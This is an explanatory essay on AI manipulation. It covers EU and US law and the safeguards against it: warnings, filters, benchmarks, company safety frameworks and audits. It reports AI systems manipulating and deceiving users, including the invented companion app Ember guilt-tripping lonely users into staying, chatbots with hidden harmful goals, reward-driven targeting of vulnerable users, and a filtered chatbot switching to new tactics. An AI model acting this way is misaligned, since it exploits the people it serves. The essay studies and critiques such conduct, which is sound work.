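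## What does the law forbid?

Taking someone's savings through a fake investment is fraud, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages. The law is less settled when a legal product steers its users for the company's benefit. In an invented example, a company trains a companion app called Ember to keep conversations going. Through training, Ember comes to sound hurt when users who mention being alone say goodbye, because this makes them stay longer. Nobody at the company asked for this. Nadia, an adult who has just moved to a new city, starts with twenty minutes an evening. Eight months later she talks to Ember for three hours a night, sleeps badly and has stopped seeing friends.

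Several laws might apply, and they differ in what a regulator or claimant has to prove.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | A manipulative technique distorted people's behaviour and caused significant harm, or was likely to |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | A platform's interface manipulates users, or a very large platform neglected a serious risk |
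| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | An unfair practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | An interface is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | A companion's design is likely to make minors emotionally dependent |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | In force | A practice misleads consumers, or injures them in a way they can't reasonably avoid |
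| US negligence law | In force | Careless design was a substantial cause of someone's injury |
| California's SB 243 | In force | A company left out a required notice or safeguard |

### A technique that distorts behaviour

The AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator must establish four things about a company's conduct:

1. It sold, supplied or used an AI system.
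2. The system used subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques had the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decided differently.
4. The result caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission says that regulators should read the bans narrowly because the penalties are so severe. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes on its page *Prohibited practices*.

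Ember's farewells probably count as a manipulative technique. According to the guidelines, the ban covers systems that learn to manipulate from their training data or from human feedback, even if no human intended it. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the company has taken suitable precautions, but Ember's training rewarded making users feel guilty. It also doesn't matter that Nadia can see what Ember is doing, because the Act's preamble includes influence that people notice but can't resist. The law therefore doesn't depend on the philosophical dispute over whether manipulation must be hidden.

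The words "aim or effect" concern the change in behaviour, but "purposefully" describes the technique, so Ember's lawyers could still argue that a technique nobody chose has no purpose. A court might reject the Commission's reading.

The change in behaviour is harder to prove. In the experiment with the companion Jessie, people talked 26 seconds longer when it pleaded with them not to leave than when it simply said goodbye. At that rate, a plea every night would add less than three hours a year. A regulator would have to show that the effect grows, or that guilt works much better on lonely people who have used the app for months. The guidelines make this easier by letting regulators consider the average member of the targeted group, and sometimes one individual if the manipulation is highly personalised.

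Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A violation also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision. One example in the guidelines is a children's game that creates unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Under the guidelines, loneliness doesn't count as a specific social or economic situation because anyone can be lonely, although exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a). A case about Ember would therefore be easier to bring for a lonely child than for Nadia.

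### Harm that builds up slowly

The AI Act can cover gradual harm. The European Commission acknowledges that psychological harm may accumulate and go unnoticed at first, and tells regulators to consider cumulative effects. It also says that brief, reversible effects may matter if they happen often. Regulators can act before anyone falls ill, because harm only has to be likely.

The guidelines include two examples close to Ember. One, an example of psychological harm, is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and could contribute to suicide. The other is an app that uses a human-like personality to make people more engaged, which falls outside the ban if it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The two apps might look the same in a single conversation, so a regulator would need evidence of what happens to users over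 time.

Suppose 10% of lonely people become seriously depressed in a year if their companion lets them leave, and 13% do if it makes them feel guilty for leaving. The guilt then causes three extra cases per 100 users. But ten of the thirteen would have become depressed anyway, so the chance that Ember caused any particular person's depression is only 3/13, or about 23%. A regulator could rely on the three extra cases, but Nadia would find it much harder to show that she was one of them.

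Detecting that difference reliably would take an experiment with about 1,800 people in each group. Ember's owner could easily run one, but a regulator usually sees only people who chose the app, many of whom were already lonely or depressed. The guidelines exclude harm that results from outside factors the company could not foresee or control, such as trouble in a user's personal life. The company would surely cite Nadia's move as such a factor.

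Akbulut and colleagues note that the AI Act defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, but that deliberately causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical. Their tests therefore measured milder outcomes. A regulator would have to combine such tests with company records and studies of existing users.

The company's records could also show what it knew. If a dashboard had linked the hurt farewells to longer sessions and worse sleep, the company could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. Failing to check for harm wouldn't necessarily protect it either, because the test in the guidelines is what a company could reasonably have foreseen.

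National authorities do most of the enforcement. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the system "highly fragmented and decentralized", which can make it harder to pursue a case that requires months of data and expertise in both software and psychology.

### Manipulative interfaces and neglected risks

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Other provisions require platforms to explain how their recommender systems work, and require the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make that feed easier for Dutch users to find, and to stop Facebook and Instagram from undoing their choice to use it.

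Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce serious risks from their design and algorithms, including risks to users' health. If a company neglects this duty, the Commission can act without proving that the design harmed a particular person. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law through addictive design, including infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could lead to compulsive use. TikTok disputed the finding.

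The Commission has also enforced the Act against deceptive interfaces. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because the platform's paid blue tick misled users about whether X had verified an account.

Most of this would not apply to Ember, because an online platform stores its users' content and shares it with the public, while Ember writes its own replies and shows them to one person. If Ember let users publish characters for others to talk to, that part of the service might qualify as an online platform. Article 25 also does not cover practices that fall under consumer or data protection law.

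### An unfair influence on a consumer's decision

Consumer law doesn't require significant harm. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a regulator needs to show that an unfair practice is likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision about a product that they would not otherwise make. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the practice changed anyone's behaviour.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with the Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban all businesses that sell to consumers online, not just platforms, from using interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states had not taken positions when the proposal came out, and the rules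 would apply only a year after entering into force.

Two clarifications in the proposal would help with Ember. Continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a consumer decision, and vulnerability could come from personal circumstances (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A regulator could then ask whether Ember's guilt-tripping is likely to keep someone in Nadia's position talking. An experiment like the one with Jessie can answer that question, but it can't show lasting psychological harm. It's less clear whether a chatbot's sentence is part of an "interface" or whether ordinary loneliness is serious enough to count as vulnerability.

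The proposal also deals directly with addictive design. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the term had never appeared in the operative part of an EU legislative text before this proposal and the KIDS Act. One measure would let users turn off addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. The objection seems particularly strong for Ember, because someone who feels guilty about saying goodbye may also feel guilty about switching off the behaviour that makes her stay.

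The KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, addresses the problem more directly but would protect only minors. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes the Act's rule against companions that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, companions also could not use a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Companies would have to assess risks before release, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring them afterwards.

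Roeingh notes that each message can seem harmless while the whole relationship makes a child dependent. The proposal doesn't define when attachment becomes dependence, so companies would have to predict this for children of very different ages. It also doesn't expressly regulate training, even though Ember learned to sound hurt through training.

### Deception and unfairness in the United States

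The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A separate law on online subscriptions requires companies to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent and offer a simple way to cancel.

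The FTC used these powers against Amazon in 2023, alleging that the company had signed people up for its Prime subscription without proper consent and then made it hard to cancel. Cancelling took at least six clicks over four pages, and staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. Shortly before the trial in September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the subscription law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms. Amazon settled days later, without admitting wrongdoing, for a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds.

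The Amazon case was easier to prove than a case against Ember would be. The injury appeared on customers' bills, and the FTC could show the court the same screens customers had seen. It also had internal documents, including one that called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". Ember's messages vary from user to user, and there may be no incriminating document because no employee invented the tactic.

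The FTC could argue that Ember deceives users by claiming to suffer when they leave. Dating services offer a partial precedent. Chen and Hiniker describe notifications that told people someone liked them, to draw them back or sell them a subscription, and say that Match Group became subject to a permanent FTC order restricting deceptive advertising. But Nadia knows that Ember is software, so Ember's company would say that no reasonable user takes the chatbot's feelings literally.

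To bring an unfairness case, the FTC would have to deal with its 1980 policy statement, which says that emotional effects don't ordinarily make a practice unfair. The statement also says that a small harm to many people can be substantial. If guilt kept 100,000 subscribers paying $15 for one more month, they would lose $1.5 million in total. The company would reply that subscribers could have closed the app and cancelled, so the FTC would need evidence that the guilt made this unreasonably hard.

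### An injury caused by careless design

Individuals can also sue. Because federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, many people suing social media companies have focused on design features such as infinite scrolling. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their services since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment. The companies said they would appeal. The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law in a case about child safety.

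The Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the woman's harm, though not necessarily the only cause. Their verdict shows that a jury can accept that a product's design harmed someone gradually, but it doesn't bind juries in other cases. Nadia could try the same approach, using her chat history, medical records and testimony from friends. She would still have to persuade jurors that she would have been better off if Ember had let her go.

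Cases about chatbots have produced fewer answers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms, but a settlement does not decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

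Mills also mentions a €5 million fine against Replika under European data protection law, partly over age checks. Such cases don't require proof of causation, since the authority only has to show that the company mishandled personal data or failed to keep children out.

### A missing notice or a blocked exit

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, avoids some of these difficulties by requiring specific safeguards. Operators of companion services must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

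But Ember could follow all these rules and still make Nadia feel guilty. An early version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a companion, but legislators removed that provision. New York and Connecticut also regulate companion chatbots. New York requires regular reminders that the companion is not human, which Nadia already knows.

China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, come closer to covering Ember's conduct. The draft published in December 2025 required emotional companion services to give users an easy way to leave and not to obstruct them. It also barred companies from making dependence a design goal. A regulator could enforce a ban on obstruction with a transcript in which a user says goodbye and the companion argues, without proving intent or psychological harm. Some cases would still be borderline,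 such as a companion that says it enjoyed the chat and asks one last question.

### Would a broad ban catch ordinary advertising?

A common objection to laws against manipulation is that they could ban much ordinary persuasion. Advertisements appeal to loneliness, vanity and fear, and a fitness app may warn someone that she is about to lose a twenty-day streak. If the law banned every influence that works partly through emotion, companies would have to drop some messages that people find helpful, and regulators could prosecute almost anyone they chose.

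The AI Act limits its ban on manipulation mainly by requiring significant harm. Under its preamble, common and legitimate advertising is not manipulative in itself. The European Commission even exempts a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Philosophers who object to manipulation regardless of its outcome would find that exemption too generous.

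This answer protects advertising but makes slow harm harder to stop. A company can steer millions of people slightly against their interests without doing any one of them harm that a regulator can prove is significant. Lowering the threshold would help with such cases, but the guidelines' other tests are too vague to replace it. Under the guidelines, for example, persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, but many honest sales pitches don't.

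Narrower rules avoid much of this trade-off. A law can ban false countdowns, hidden cancellation buttons and companion chatbots that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye, without deciding whether all emotional advertising is manipulative. But software can find a new tactic faster than a legislature can ban it. The simulated booking chatbot, for example, stopped giving false confirmations and began talking users out of their trips. The Digital Fairness Act would partly address this by letting the Commission add practices to its list of banned designs without a new law, while keeping a general ban for practices not on the list.

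## Which safeguards work?

A law can forbid a manipulative design, but someone still has to find it in a product and remove it. A company can collect less data about the user, train the system on a different reward, block certain outputs, or warn the user while the system is influencing them. Auditors can also examine the whole sequence of interactions afterwards.

### Giving the system less data

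Removing a chatbot's profile of the user would probably weaken its arguments only slightly. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added less than half a point on a 100-point scale, since a chatbot can get much of the information it needs from the conversation.

Limits on data may do more to prevent targeting. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained used background information to pick out the few users who would reward harmful encouragement. In the invented figures used earlier to explain this, sound advice earned a thumbs-up from 70% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement earned one from 10% and 90%. If the chatbot thinks there is a probability *q* that a user is vulnerable, encouragement earns more approval only when

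0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) > 0.2*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*)

This is true when *q* is above 6/13, or about 46%. If the chatbot's only information is that 2% of users are vulnerable, its best strategy is to give everyone sound advice. A limit on data therefore removes the incentive if it keeps the chatbot's estimate below 46%, but a few revealing messages could push the estimate back up.

### Changing the reward

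A platform can also rank posts by what users would choose on reflection, for instance by surveying them, but this may reduce engagement. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a penalty for shifting users' preferences reduced engagement by 8% to 30%, depending on the recommender used for comparison. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested on real users reduced engagement much less, by at most 22 seconds a day on any platform, but they also changed users very little.

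Facebook's own changes show that safeguards vary in how much they reduce use. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes how Facebook once gave an angry reaction five times the weight of a like. When Facebook cut that weight to zero in 2020, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were just as active as before. A larger change did reduce use. In early 2018, Mark Zuckerberg said that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had reduced use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes for each daily user.

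A new objective can also backfire. In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that prompted comments and reshares, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that staff later warned the change rewarded outrage. People comment on posts that enrage them, so comment counts are a poor measure of whether an interaction was worthwhile.

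Chatbot developers face a similar problem with immediate ratings. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes a month-long trial by the UK's AI Security Institute with 3,500 people. The researchers adjusted models' internal activity to vary how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. Over the month, people sought more companionship from the AI but enjoyed it less. Emotional conversations improved their mood at the time but brought no lasting benefit to their psychological or social wellbeing.

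A developer who trained on each day's mood would therefore reward conversations that do nothing for users in the long run. Measuring wellbeing after a month would avoid this, but each score would take a month to get, and many other things in a user's life would affect it. A compromise might be to keep training on quick ratings and use slower trials to decide which version to release.

### Blocking outputs

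Developers can tell a model not to use certain tactics, or filter its replies. Google DeepMind's policy experiments suggest that such instructions reduce the tactics more than the influence. When a model with a hidden goal was told not to deceive, it used far fewer manipulative tactics, but almost as many people switched sides as without that instruction. Filtering can also lead a model to switch tactics, as when the simulated booking chatbot stopped inventing confirmations and began discouraging trips.

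A narrow rule is easier to check. If a company forbids its AI companion to argue when a user says goodbye, a tester can send hundreds of farewells and read the replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did. Flourish, the wellbeing app, used no manipulative tactics in response to 200 farewells. If its true rate were 1.5%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none in 200, so the rate is probably lower. But the test didn't cover what Flourish does at other points in a conversation or after months of use.

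### Controls, breaks and friction

Some safeguards give users more control over a system without changing the system itself. In the Mozilla study *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's feedback buttons with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. Compared with having no working button, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

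Time limits can work if people choose them. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave some of their roughly 2,000 American participants an app that let them set daily limits for their phones. Over twelve weeks, the app reduced their use of social media and similar apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants had no financial reason to use the limits, so many evidently wanted help cutting down.

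Platforms' own reminders can be far weaker. TikTok's screen-time tool prompted teenagers after an hour, but they could enter a passcode and carry on. TikTok found that the tool reduced their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024.

Friction adds a small delay or effort before an action. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) studied an app that does this. When someone opens a distracting app, one sec makes them wait briefly and then asks whether they want to continue. Among 280 users, people gave up on 36% of attempts, and after six weeks they tried to open the apps 37% less often than in the first week. These users had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, and the field study had no control group, so the effect on an average user would probably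 be smaller. In a separate experiment, the option to back out helped more than the delay, while a message asking people to think about their decision had no effect.

A break interrupts stepwise engagement only if the system can't draw the user back in. A video app that shows a break reminder at nine o'clock and sends a tempting notification at ten past may undo the reminder's effect.

### Warnings during a conversation

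*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) reports on an interface that exposes manipulation during a chat. The analysis covered 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they had no strong opinion about. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky choices. Participants sent it seven to ten messages.

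After the chatbot's third reply, 238 participants, chosen at random, saw a notice warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. These participants could click to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve. They could also open a summary of the conversation. The other 250 participants talked to the same chatbot without warnings.

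Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the chat. The ratings of people without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 3.3 points (78% less) for people with warnings. With a difference of this size (*d* = 0.50), a randomly chosen person without warnings would have moved further towards the goal than a randomly chosen person with warnings about 64% of the time.

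The warnings also lowered people's trust in the chatbot's good intentions, which averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale with warnings and 5.0 without. They had a smaller effect on whether people planned to follow its advice. Even with the warnings, about 40% of participants' messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. People more often argued with its claims or asked for something more specific.

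This is a strong result for a single conversation, but the interface displayed the chatbot's own record of which tactic it planned to use, made before each reply. The interface would not have that record in ordinary use. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately. A language model's labels hardly matched theirs, with agreement scores between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

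Even a much better detector could give too many false alarms. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative, and the detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 replies, it would flag 90 manipulative ones and 495 harmless ones. Only about 15% of its warnings would be right, so users would probably learn to ignore them.

The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so the warnings may have helped people recognise manipulation or made them discount everything the chatbot said. A follow-up could attach false warnings to good advice and measure how much of the advice people reject. It should also let people end the conversation at any time, because that may be the best response to a manipulative chatbot.

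### Prebunking and labels

Prebunking teaches people about manipulative techniques before they encounter them. It needs no access to the system, so a school or public agency can do it. Smith and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found average effects of about *d* = 0.35 to 0.43. Smith and colleagues' own result was a little larger, perhaps because a warning about a particular sentence is easier to apply than a lesson learned earlier. But the studies used different messages and measures, so the difference may not be meaningful.

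Effects tend to be smaller outside the laboratory. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues ran short videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube advertisements. Within a day, viewers were about 5% better at recognising the techniques than people who had not seen them. Recognising a technique in a quiz question is also easier than resisting it when it comes from an AI companion one has talked to for months.

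Labels that only identify a message as AI-generated seem to protect people less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 points on average. Most people believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly change how much the message persuaded them.

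This makes sense, because people can know who wrote an argument without knowing what is wrong with it. With DISARM, people could click on a tagged reply to see the tactic and the goal it might serve. Knowing the goal may not be enough either. In the shopping experiment described earlier, people chose sponsored products nearly as often when a chatbot disclosed the sponsorship as when it didn't. Smith and colleagues also cite research in which people felt more pressure to follow an adviser's recommendation after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest.

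### How testers look for manipulation

A company can't fix a manipulative model until it notices the problem. Gausen lists five ways to test for undue influence, starting with the cheapest.

| Method | What testers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Send set prompts and score the replies | Behaviour that develops over a conversation |
| Simulated conversations | Have another model play the user | Ways in which real people respond differently |
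| Expert probing | Ask specialists to provoke bad behaviour | How often it happens in ordinary use |
| Usage monitoring | Analyse conversations after release | What users would have done otherwise |
| Trials with people | Assign people at random and measure changes | Rare or severe harms, which researchers can't ethically cause |

DarkBench, which Kran and colleagues published in 2025, is an early test of the first kind. It has 660 prompts covering six categories, including sycophancy, attempts to keep the user talking, and "sneaking", such as altering the meaning of a text when asked only to rephrase it. Across 14 models, other language models judged that 48% of replies contained a dark pattern, ranging from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for sneaking. Many of the prompts encourage dark patterns, for example by asking the chatbot to be a friend, so the 48% figure does not estimate how often they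 occur in everyday use. The models tested are also long out of date.

Later benchmarks test whole conversations. In OpenDeception, by Wu and colleagues, one model tries to achieve a goal at the expense of another model that plays the user. Eleven models showed deceptive intentions in more than 80% of cases, and their deception succeeded more than half the time. The models were placed in roles that encourage deception, however, and a simulated victim may be more or less gullible than a person. Akbulut and colleagues argue that no benchmark can fully measure manipulation, because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind or behaviour.

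Monitoring real users' conversations can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic used an automated classifier to search nearly 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort people's beliefs, values or actions, according to *How often do AI chatbots lead users down a harmful path?*. But a transcript rarely records what the person did next, so it can show only that a reply might have misled them.

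Gausen considers randomised trials the best way to measure the effect on people. Google DeepMind's experiments support this, because the number of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how many people changed their minds. But trials are too slow to run on every small update, so companies will need quicker tests to decide which versions to put through a trial.

### Where companies draw the line

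Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes settings. The change must also make severe harm more likely than it would be without generative AI. The company calls this threshold exploratory.

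If a model's results cross a lower alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. A model that reaches the critical level needs safeguards and a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Internal reviewers must approve this before an external release. They may consider what competitors already offer, so a dangerous rival product can make a release easier to justify.

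Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that it was more effective at manipulation than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models. The comparison with earlier models is only partly reassuring, because small gains can add up undetected. If each new model were 3% more effective than the last and the tests could not detect improvements smaller than 10%, every new model would pass, but the fifth would be about 16% more effective than the original. A fixed threshold avoids this problem if the company sets it well. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

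The threshold covers influence that builds up over many interactions, but the framework treats manipulation as a form of misuse. That fits a propagandist who uses Gemini to win an election better than it fits a company whose own training teaches an AI companion to keep lonely people using it, because in the second case nobody is misusing the product.

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The company argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing.

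OpenAI has since included harmful manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. The framework lists manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It defines capability levels for the other three but not for manipulation. OpenAI says monitoring after release may be a better safeguard than testing models beforehand.

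Monitoring is useful against influence operations because investigators can look for suspicious accounts and ban them. It is a weaker safeguard when the model itself is the problem. OpenAI noticed within days that a GPT-4o update was flattering users, but only after releasing it. A specific test for sycophancy might have stopped the release.

According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the company's legal compliance framework covers harmful manipulation, but the thresholds in its voluntary safety policy do not. Anthropic also tests whether its models will help run malicious influence campaigns, as one of its system cards shows. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) groups harmful manipulation with weapons and cybersecurity in its assessment of dangerous capabilities.

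### Checking the sequence

Most filters and fixed questions check one reply at a time, so they can miss manipulation that depends on timing. In the game that Dezfouli and colleagues used, the steering was visible only in the order of the rewards. An auditor who counted them would have found exactly 25 on each square, as the rules required.

Ember, the invented companion app, could hide a pattern in the same way. Suppose it tells Nadia "I was looking forward to talking tonight" on 25 of the 30 evenings when she mentions plans with friends, but on only 2 of the 60 other evenings. A filter would pass the sentence every time because it is friendly and contains no threat or false claim about the world. Yet Ember says it mainly when Nadia might leave, on 83% of those evenings compared with 3% of the others. To find this pattern, an auditor needs to see each message and what came before it.

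Outsiders usually lack that information. They have black-box access, meaning they can use a system and observe what it does but can't look inside. Morosini and colleagues point out that a personalised system responds to a user's whole history, so auditors can't test every case. Their accounts on X could react to a post in four ways, which allows 4<sup>50</sup> possible histories over 50 posts, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

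Experiments run by the platforms would provide the strongest evidence, but they are rare and happen only if a platform agrees. An auditor would need several kinds of access to examine stepwise influence properly.

| Access | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Ordered logs of what each user saw and did | Whether the system changes its behaviour after particular responses |
| The alternatives it considered, with their scores | Whether it passed over a less manipulative option |
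| Training rewards, written instructions and changes to them | Whether a tactic was learned or someone wrote it |
| Results of the company's own experiments | Whether the company knew of a harmful effect |
| A copy of the system to rerun on altered histories | Whether an earlier response caused a later message |
| A randomly chosen group without the feature | Whether the sequence changed what users did |

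George and colleagues propose an audit in which a small model checks whether someone's behaviour has drifted outside the normal range. This audit would need only logs. The last two kinds of access would help to distinguish drift caused by steering from drift caused by a new job or a change of mood.

Such logs would contain some of the most private things people write, and removing names would not stop someone from inferring a good deal about the writers, as Zaman and Garimella's work on ChatGPT histories shows. It would be safer to keep the logs on a secure computer, let auditors run approved analyses there, and release only results about large groups.
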